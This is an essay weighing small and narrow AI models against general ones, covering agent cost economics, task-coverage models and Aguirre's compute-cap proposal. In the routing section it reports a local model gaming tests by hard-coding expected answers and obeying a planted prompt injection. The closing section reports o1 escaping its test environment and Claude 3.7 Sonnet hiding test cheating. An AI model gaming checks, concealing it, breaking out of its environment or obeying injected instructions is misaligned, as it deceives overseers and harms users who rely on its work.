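Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia argue that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, defines a small model as one that can run on a common consumer device quickly enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that included most models with under 10 billion parameters. The researchers claim that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better than large models do, and cost less for the vast majority of uses.

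Belcak and colleagues base their argument on how agents work. An agent's software may call a language model dozens of times in one job, to interpret a request, fill in a database query or summarise a result. Each call uses only a few of a general model's abilities. Other software usually has to read the answer, so a reply in the wrong format can stop the job. A small model trained on one format may make that mistake less often. As evidence that small models are capable enough, the researchers cite an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools.

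"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model involves between a thirtieth and a tenth of the delay, energy and computation of running one with 70 to 175 billion. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, so the estimate mostly reflects the difference in size. It applies less well to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses only 13 billion of its parameters at a time and so needs about twice the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model, though all of its parameters must fit in memory.

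Belcak and colleagues also estimate how many calls small specialised models could take over in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls | Work that still suits a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% | System design, planning and debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates work across online tools and services | 40% | Reasoning in several steps, long conversations |
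| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots and simulated input | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

They based these estimates on what each agent does and report no test in which they replaced the calls. The share of calls can also differ a lot from the share of cost. If 60 percent of calls are replaceable but account for only 30 percent of the bill, making those calls 20 times cheaper cuts the bill by 28.5 percent.

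Their procedure for converting an agent to small models begins while the agent is still using a large one. The developer records the agent's calls and the large model's answers, then removes personal and confidential details. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. Software sorts them into groups of similar requests, such as extracting data or summarising one type of document. The developer chooses a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on the examples, sometimes with the large model as its teacher. The developer then retrains the small models, and the router that chooses among them, as the work changes.

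Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They answer that fine-tuning can make a small model reliable enough for its task, and that agents break hard problems into parts simple enough for such a model. The second answer depends on someone being able to divide the job well, which Ngo doubted in his reply to Drexler.

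Belcak and colleagues accept the second objection as valid. A provider of a general model can pool requests from many customers and keep its processors busy, while a company's specialised model may sit idle for most of the day. Suppose a processor costs $3 an hour and can handle 20 million tokens in that time. A million tokens cost 15 cents if the processor is always busy, but $3 if it is busy only 5 percent of the time, which is several times what DeepSeek charges for its cheap general model. The company also has to pay people to run the system. Belcak and colleagues say "the jury is still out", but they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models.

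The third objection is that the industry has invested so much in large models that it may never switch. They accept that this is possible too, but think the advantages of small models could overcome it.

Belcak and colleagues also promised to publish critiques of the paper. Nvidia's correspondence page carries a letter from July 2025 and mentions a backlog. The letter's author, Alexei Novikov, liked the paper but noted that many people see reasoning models as an alternative to the agent workflows it describes. If one model can plan and complete a whole job, there are fewer simple calls to hand over to small models. Belcak replied that small models can reason too. Anthropic later found that single agents often beat teams of subagents, which strengthens Novikov's point. Novikov also suggested that small models could be useful to banks, which often can't send confidential data to an outside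 provider.

### How many tasks it takes to break even

A company that builds a specialised model pays up front and saves a little on each task. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose building and maintaining the model costs $200,000, and it cuts the cost of a task from 5 cents to half a cent:

$200,000 ÷ ($0.05 − $0.005) ≈ 4.4 million tasks

That is about 12,000 tasks a day for a year, which a large bank or retailer might easily have and a small firm would not. Now suppose the general model's price falls by 41 percent, to 2.95 cents a task:

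$200,000 ÷ ($0.0295 − $0.005) ≈ 8.2 million tasks

The 41 percent is the fall in Ramp's average token price since March, which *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports. Part of the fall came from firms moving to cheaper models, but a company considering a specialised model could do that too.

Prices could fall much further during the model's life. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. If the general model's 5-cent price fell by that much at the end of each quarter, the specialised model would save 4.5 cents a task in the first quarter, then about 2.2, 0.9 and 0.2 cents. By the fifth quarter the general model would be cheaper. The company would need about 2.6 million tasks in each of the first four quarters to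 recover its $200,000. Roodman measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, so prices for office work may fall more slowly. The company could also pay to move its specialised model to a cheaper base.

A mid-tier general model may be a better comparison than the most expensive one. According to a headline in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026), mid-tier models offer 90 percent of the top models' capability at a sixth of the cost. If a mid-tier model can do the 5-cent task for a sixth of the price, about 0.83 cents, the specialised model saves only a third of a cent per task and would need 60 million tasks to break even.

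Token prices fell in 2026, but *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting graphics processors rose. Companies that rented processors to run a small model therefore faced rising costs while general models got cheaper.

These calculations assume that the two models do the job equally well, but a difference in quality can matter more than the price of tokens. Fin says its model resolved two more of every hundred customer issues than frontier models did. If an unresolved issue costs $5 in staff time, that difference is worth 10 cents an issue, over twice the 4.5 cents saved on running costs in the first example. A small model that resolved two fewer would add more in staff costs than it saved in running costs.

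### Using both through routing

Routing lets a company use cheap models without relying on them for everything. It sends each request to the cheapest model that should be able to handle it, and passes hard requests to a stronger one. Suppose a small model tries every task for half a cent and passes a fifth of them to a frontier model that charges 5 cents:

0.5 + (0.2 × 5) = 1.5 cents a task

The average cost of 1.5 cents per task is 70 percent less than the 5 cents it would cost to use the frontier model for everything, but the saving depends on spotting the small model's failures. If 5 in every 100 tasks contain unnoticed mistakes, and each mistake costs $1, the average cost rises by 5 cents to 6.5 cents. Using the frontier model for everything would then have been cheaper, if it had got those tasks right.

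*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a working example. Mane, a software engineer at Philo, divides agent work among three models. A frontier model plans, reviews and decides whether a change is correct. A rented open-weight model reads large bodies of code and condenses them. A 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, running on a computer at Mane's desk, writes code to a given description. This local model handles most of the tokens, but the two paid models account for most of the spending.

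Mane found it more useful to sort steps by type than by difficulty. If someone can write a test for the result before the step runs, the step counts as labour and goes to the cheapest model that passes the test. Otherwise, it counts as judgement and goes to the frontier model. A step that sounds mechanical, such as "Update the config to match", may still require deciding which of two settings is right.

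The local model came close to a frontier model at making changes that Mane had already described, but it was poor at checking its own work. On one task, it wrote the expected answer directly into the code in 10 of 13 configurations so that a test passed, when an honest agent would have reported the failure. In another trial, it followed a harmless instruction planted in a project file 16 times out of 20. A stronger model therefore has to check the work. Mane has it read only the final change and the original description, because the saving would disappear if it had to read everything the cheap model read.

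Mane gives no figure for the total saving. Ramp, which sells a routing service, advertises an average saving of 40 percent and shows one session that cost $45.62 instead of $297.85. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking test in which Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one set-up, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7 percent excludes developers' time, which could be a large part of the cost for a company with few tasks.

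Mane's cheap models are general. A company could use narrow models in their place, but without any general models, it would usually need a person to handle the steps that require judgement.

### Does this route avoid general models?

Small specialised models can depend on general ones at several stages. DeepSeek's small models started as general models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and were then trained on the output of another general model. In Nvidia's procedure, a general model does the job first, and the small model is trained on its answers. The specialist image models that Hinton and colleagues built in 2015 also began as copies of a general model. Half of their training images came from outside their specialty, partly to keep them from overfitting to the few examples they had within it.

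Developers can sometimes do without a stronger teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which a model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and uses it to score attempts it made without that information. Someone still has to supply the extra information, and the model has to be good enough to use it, which in practice usually means it has already had broad training.

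A ban on new general models would also not remove the ones people have already downloaded. Developers could go on making students from Qwen or Kimi for years, but they would no longer get better teachers and base models, which Fin credits for part of Apex's improvement. If companies were allowed to train general models but not sell access to them, they could still make students from new models, although few would pay to train a frontier model just for that.

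The remaining option is to train a narrow model from scratch on data from its own field. This worked for AlphaFold and for weather forecasting, but it may not work for every skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task to investigate when broad training is necessary. A network is given 64 bits, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. It must also learn which positions count. The task has four easy versions, which each depend on a different set of 4 positions, and a hard version that depends on all 16. Extra bits indicate which version the network must solve.

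Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five versions, and 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the hard version alone learned it. The hard version is difficult to learn alone because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 correct positions also does no better than chance. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks learned the four easy answers first and then combined them.

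The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill, but the networks needed practice only on the parts of the hard task, not on unrelated subjects. A developer of a contract-reading model might similarly need to teach it grammar, dates and arithmetic, but not protein folding. It is hard to know in advance which simpler skills matter, and a developer who trains a model on almost everything doesn't have to find out. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that driverless cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text, so it is unclear how many valuable jobs need this kind of broad training.

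They also tested ways of turning a general model into a narrow one. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, and further training on the chosen task then repairs the damage. On the task of recognising only handwritten even digits, pruned networks reached 97 percent accuracy with fewer neurons and fewer examples than networks that were distilled or trained from scratch. The results were similar for predicting Python code. Pruning Llama 3.2, a general model with about a billion parameters, needed much less data than distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a new network.

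That comparison favours pruning, because the pruned model kept much of what it had learned while the distilled student started untrained. DeepSeek's students started from trained models, so the result doesn't show that pruning would beat distillation as companies practise it. Michaud and colleagues also say they didn't fully tune their language-model experiments. They didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities, so the models were smaller but not necessarily narrow. In the artificial task, after they pruned a network for one skill, a little training could often restore another. Adding a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero removed the unwanted skill in the example they show.

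For Python, removing parts of the model at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important to the task, so the model apparently had no separate set of "Python neurons". Michaud and colleagues still think it may be possible to extract a narrow skill if a general model's ability consists of many separate skills, even when each one is spread across the network. If that ability comes mainly from a single method of reasoning that the model applies to everything, a narrow model would need the same method to match the general model at its task, and it might then be able to learn many other tasks.

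## How much value is lost if some tasks are left out

A collection of narrow systems will probably never cover every task that people pay for, because some tasks are too rare to justify a system and others have too little data to train one. The lost value could be small or enormous, depending on how much of AI's value lies in uncommon tasks and how useful it is to do some tasks quickly and cheaply when the tasks around them are still slow and expensive.

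### Rare tasks

Suppose an economy has a million tasks that AI could do, ranked by how much value AI would add compared with leaving the task to people. The first is worth $1 billion, the second $500 million, the third about $333 million, and the k-th $1 billion divided by k. City sizes and word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, but task values may not.

If a narrow system costs $1 million to build, developers will stop at the 1,000th task, which is worth exactly that much:

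First 1,000 tasks: $1 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ $7.5 billion

All million tasks: $1 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ $14.4 billion

Narrow systems would cover 1,000 of the million tasks but capture 52 percent of the value, or 45 percent after subtracting the cost of building them. The other 999,000 tasks are worth $6.9 billion together, but none is worth enough to justify building a separate system for it.

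Drexler's answer to this problem was to automate the development of new services, which would make each one cheaper to build. In this example, lower building costs have the following effect:

| Cost of building one system | Systems worth building | Share of total value, before building costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 52% |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 68% |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 84% |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

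Nearly complete coverage is therefore possible, but only if the cost falls a thousandfold, and each tenfold cut adds only about 16 percentage points. AI agents might reduce the cost of writing and testing software that much. The cost of data would be harder for them to reduce, because a task that comes up forty times a year still produces only forty examples.

These percentages are very sensitive to how quickly value falls with rank. If the total stays at $14.4 billion and the building cost at $1 million, but value falls with the square of the rank, so that the tenth task is worth a hundredth of the first, then 93 systems cover 99 percent of the value. If value falls only with the square root of the rank, so that the hundredth task is worth a tenth of the first, only 51 systems are worth building, and they cover less than 1 percent. There is no good measurement of which curve the real economy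 follows.

Economists have found a similar sensitivity in wage forecasts. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity instead of value and assume that technology automates ever more complex ones. If the distribution has a thick enough tail of very complex tasks, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever.

A general model can deliver much more value than society would lose without it. In the same example, suppose a general model can deliver 80 percent of the value of every task, with no building cost for each one. A specialist then adds only the remaining 20 percent, so it pays for itself on the first 200 tasks instead of the first 1,000. Together, the general model and 200 specialists deliver 88 percent of the total value. If a ban removed the general model, developers would build the other 800 specialists, and narrow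 systems would deliver 52 percent. Society would lose 36 percentage points, less than half of the 80 percent that the general model could deliver alone.

### Tasks that need one another

In that example, leaving out a task loses only the value of that task. But many tasks are worth little alone. For example, a fast, cheap architect doesn't help a family much if there is nobody to wire the house.

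Suppose a firm of 100 people makes a product that takes ten tasks, with ten people on each, and that every unit of the product needs a fixed amount of every task. AI then takes over five of the tasks at no cost and at any speed. If the 50 people who used to do them leave, the firm saves their wages but makes no more than before, because the other five tasks go no faster. If they move to the other five tasks, twice as many people work on each and output doubles. Automating a share s of the work in this way multiplies output by:

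1 ÷ (1 − s)

Output therefore doubles at 50 percent automation, and reaches five times its original level at 80 percent and twenty times at 95 percent. The last few tasks matter most, so an economy where narrow systems covered 80 percent of the work would produce a quarter as much as one where general systems covered 95 percent.

This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on LessWrong, does the same calculation for knowledge work and looks for evidence on what share of it humans must do. It concludes that the published estimates all come from studies of how people spend their time now, which may be very different from the minimum human time the work requires. For example, an accountant who spends a day a week in meetings might need to spend only an hour in them.

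The formula also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. A payroll clerk may need years of training to become an electrician, and may not want to.

### Weak links and substitution

The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans is only part of the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more.

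Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because businesses can often use more of what has become cheap. A restaurant with cheap delivery and expensive waiters can sell more takeaways. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 when proportions are fixed. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, businesses use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

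Suppose AI makes each task it covers ten times cheaper, rather than free, and that people can move between tasks. If labour is the only input and all tasks start out equally important, output rises by a factor of:

(s × 0.1^(1−σ) + 1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (1−σ))

When σ is 1, this becomes 10^s. Some results are:

| Share of tasks covered | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
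| 80% | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Full coverage raises output tenfold in every column, but the economy loses much less output from partial coverage when tasks substitute more easily for one another. At 80 percent coverage, it produces 36 percent of its full-coverage output if proportions are fixed, and 63 percent if σ is 1.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a σ of 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the value for tasks should be lower still. They also note that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, its falling price should have raised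 that share.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while people stayed in their present work. For software, which makes up about 2 percent of the economy, output would rise by 2 percent if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if it were 0.3. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain is a little under a fifth. These gains are so low partly because workers can't switch to other tasks. The earlier formula, which lets them switch, gives a gain of 50 percent for the same third of the economy, even with fixed proportions.

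The historical estimate is a stronger argument for covering more tasks. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks still done without them limit total output.

But the machines that produced this growth were nearly all narrow. Combine harvesters and welding robots, for example, each do one kind of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks businesses had automated rose from a third in 1950 to about 81 percent in 2023, so a series of narrow inventions can automate much of an economy over 70 years. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each sector's tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic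 measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as these shares imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, once with all tasks eventually automated and once with 3 percent always left to people. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is 13 percent above its existing trend, and leaving 3 percent of tasks to people makes no visible difference to income for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people, so leaving those tasks out loses nearly all the potential income within a few decades.

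*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to bottlenecks of this kind. The pace of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

### When one bad part spoils the whole

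A task can also hold back the rest by being done badly. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, although nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. The economist Michael Kremer later named a model of production after the O-ring. In his model, the quality of the result is found by multiplying together the quality of every task.

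Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a worker does five tasks, each at a quality of 0.6 out of 1. A machine takes over one at the same quality, and the extra time raises the other four to 0.7:

Before: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

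After: 0.6 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.14

The result is worth almost twice as much, even though the machine does the task no better than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm can't evaluate the automation of each task separately, because automating one changes what it gains by automating the next. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the tasks that still need people become more valuable.

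In O-ring production, the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together, so leaving out one task can lose much of the product's value. This also gives specialists an advantage where they are more accurate. If a product needs ten tasks and a general model does each at a quality of 0.9, the product has a quality of 0.35. Ten specialists at 0.99 would raise that to 0.90. The improvement might be worth paying for ten specialists if a company makes aircraft engines, but probably not if it sends out newsletters.

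The value lost also depends on where the omitted tasks fall in the workflow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run neighbouring steps as a single chain. Suppose a job has six steps that each take a person 15 minutes. AI can do three of them almost instantly, but a person needs 10 minutes to check the work each time AI hands it back. The job takes about 55 minutes if the three AI steps are consecutive, and about 75 if they alternate with human steps. Narrow systems that do scattered steps can therefore save a much smaller share of the time than their share of the steps.

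### RAND's two worlds

The RAND Corporation's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate the total loss. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace workers and researchers entirely. Both scenarios start from the same American economy in 2025 and run to 2045.

Output in each world depends on capital, technology and labour:

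Tool World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × human workers)^0.65

Agent World: output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (human workers + ω × AI agents))^0.65

ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. If agents doubled the effective workforce, output would immediately rise by 57 percent, since 2^0.65 is about 1.57. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how many agents each unit can run. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of output on this hardware, and its price falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of the 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help to multiply themselves, so their number grows faster than the hardware.

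Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the researchers, and each does the work of between 1 and 20 people. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of these assumptions:

| World | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World |
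|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | Slightly lower |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 times |

A few explosive runs raise the Agent World average. If the median growth rates are compounded over 20 years, Agent World's economy ends up about 65 percent larger than Tool World's, which is still a large difference but far less than 3.55 times. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster. Most of Agent World's advantage also comes late. With future output discounted at 8 percent a year, Tool World would need only 10 to 23 percent more output over the whole period to be as attractive as Agent World, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk.

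The results depend most on how many agents each unit of computing can run, and then on spending on computing and the agents' productivity in research. Sytsma describes the number of agents per unit as highly speculative and varies it a thousandfold. Agents add little to growth if they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but if they make up 90 percent or more, annual growth in Agent World is at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045.

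These results are a poor estimate of what a society would lose by choosing narrow AI. Sytsma describes Tool World as having narrow, specialised systems, but AI in that world also can't work alone in the model. A driverless taxi is narrow and replaces a driver, so it belongs in neither world. Tools in the model also speed up research but don't directly help other workers, such as nurses or builders, which is one reason Tool World grows only 0.2 points faster than an economy without further AI. The gap between the two worlds therefore combines the value of autonomy with the value of breadth, and a world of autonomous narrow systems would probably fall between them.

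Agent World may also be too optimistic. Its agents are perfect substitutes for people in all work, so it has no weak links between human and AI labour. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much lower if agents needed people to work alongside them.

### Broad automation or research?

Narrow AI might not need to cover most tasks if it covered the most important ones. Scientific research is the obvious candidate, since a single discovery can benefit everyone. AlphaFold, for example, is valuable despite earning very little. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

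Erdil and Barnett start with how much growth comes from research and development (R&D). Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for 0.2 points of that. Erdil and Barnett add about as much for public R&D, which brings the total to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Much of the rest came from practice, better management and the spread of known methods.

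Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect automating everything else to add more. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D.

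They also doubt that AI could automate research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Agents have since become much better at long computer tasks, but research still requires the laboratory work.

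*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why research might be automated early. Researchers are expensive, so costly AI would be worth using to replace them. Research also tolerates failure, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. General models have since settled an open problem in mathematics while still failing at many office tasks, which fits this argument. But the reply is mainly about AI research, so it supports the case for narrow scientific tools only indirectly.

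A better reply is that growth statistics separate things that depend on each other. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the statistics count the purchase as capital deepening, but the hospital couldn't have bought a scanner if researchers hadn't invented it. Without new inventions, companies would eventually run out of useful equipment to add. So R&D probably contributes well over a fifth. Erdil and Barnett anticipate part of this objection. They calculate that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, a 1 percent increase in R&D spending would raise output by only about half as much as a 1 percent increase in labour.

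The strongest reason to expect most from scientific tools is their potential to improve health. A commenter on the forum reply points out that curing cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on output, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also suggests that gains in health could matter more than growth. Jones values an American life at $10 million when estimating how much to spend on avoiding catastrophes. At that rate, a treatment that cut a person's risk of dying by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 to that person, more than a year of output per head. For 340 million Americans, the total would be $34 trillion, very little of which would appear in output statistics. A narrow system could contribute to such a treatment, although better predictions alone wouldn't shorten the human trials.

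Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, thousands of narrow systems could automate work across an economy without general systems, as machines did in the twentieth century. But Erdil and Barnett's argument implies that a few brilliant scientific tools would be unlikely to capture most of AI's value as measured by output statistics.

### How the total changes the answer

Narrow AI's share of the value depends on which total is used, and even more so when tasks need one another. Take an economy that produces 100 units without AI and needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If narrow systems automate half the work and people move to the rest, output rises to 200, a gain of 100. The table compares that gain with what general systems could achieve:

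| Share of work general AI could automate | Gain from general AI | Narrow AI's gain as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 67% |
| 80% | 400 | 25% |
| 95% | 1,900 | 5% |

The narrow systems are equally good in every row, but they capture most of the value if general AI would cover only slightly more of the work, and very little if it would cover nearly all of it. Easier substitution or counting better health would change the percentages, and better health could add a great deal to the value of narrow scientific tools. If automation continues at its historical pace, the first row may be a reasonable guide for the next decade or two. A society deciding whether to give up general AI permanently would have to consider the last row.

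## Whether giving up generality would make AI safer, and at what cost

Some narrow systems are dangerous in the wrong hands, so giving up generality would not by itself make AI safe. It would do more to prevent a capable system from acting on its own in ways people can't stop. The cost depends on what a government forbids. The best-known proposal would leave many general models on sale, so it would cost much less than relying on narrow systems alone.

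### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst dangers come from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Some systems have mainly one of these properties: a program that bids in auctions acts alone but does one simple thing, AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else, and a small language model can be used for almost any task but does hard ones badly. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these and, with more effort, systems that have two of the properties.

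A system with the autonomy, generality and intelligence of top experts could replace people completely and design better versions of itself. Aguirre expects companies and armies to hand it more and more decisions, because those that refused would lose to rivals that didn't. He compares the people nominally in charge to a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does.

He proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. He estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the training cap is about 50 times that. He also estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed roughly 10²⁰ operations a second to match human speed on a set of reasoning puzzles, so the running cap would have limited o3 to about human speed on those puzzles.

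Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or that it used at least ten times less computation than the caps allow. Aguirre adds a system of licences. The examples in the last column apply his definitions, in some cases to newer systems:

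| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing | A spelling checker |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case | AlphaFold, GPT-4 |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits | o3, a driverless car that drives better than experts |
| 3 | All three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on risk, permanent off-switch and other safeguards | Probably Claude Fable 5.2 working as an agent |
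| 4 | Any model above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | None when Aguirre wrote |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Aguirre would ban systems outright only above the caps, and would allow the three-way combination below them if the developer could guarantee a limit on the risk. In practice, that would be close to a ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) states that current methods can't give strong assurances of this kind about frontier systems.

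Placing Fable 5.2 in tier 3 is debatable. Frontier agents can do a day's work or more without help, which meets Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy. But he counts a model as general only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and in Epoch AI's tests, Fable didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees on any task. A regulator's judgement on that point could decide whether Anthropic may keep selling its best model.

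Two documents from 2026 restate parts of the proposal. Casper and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reproduce Aguirre's diagram of the three properties and suggest research on limiting each one. They say that even a car that outdrove every human would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a broader range of supporters, from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute, with which Aguirre is affiliated. The declaration sets no limit on generality, but it calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for independent review before anyone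 develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control.

### What the proposal would cost

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that without superhuman general systems "we may lose surprisingly little." In medicine, for example, better tools would help existing researchers do more. The chapter quotes the economist Michael Webb's opinion that models the size of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Webb was making an informed guess, and he assumed that developers could keep improving models of that size.

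Aguirre's "Tool AI" also includes general models of roughly human ability. A developer might use half its permitted computation for broad training and half for a particular field, giving the model superhuman skill in that field and near-human ability elsewhere. Fin and Cursor already do something similar on a smaller scale. Such models could still handle many of the rare tasks that don't justify a dedicated system. The main loss would be work that only highly autonomous expert systems could do, which accounts for much of the gap between RAND's two worlds.

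Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His answer is that a society can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe. How long a delay would be worthwhile depends heavily on the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, but building it now carried a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people:

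Expected deaths from building it now: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

Deaths from each year of delay: 0.1 × 60 million = 6 million

If waiting removed the risk entirely, a delay of up to 13 years would save lives on average. If the risk were 0.1 percent, that limit would be 16 months. Including future generations in the calculation would favour waiting, while including AI's other benefits would favour speed. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

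### Whether the limits would hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that AI will remain a tool. The book's website cites the same demand for agents that Gwern described. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025.

The website also argues that training itself makes models behave more like agents, even when developers don't want it to. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Users reported that Claude hid some of this cheating. Training rewards whatever succeeds, including persistence and cheating that goes unnoticed.

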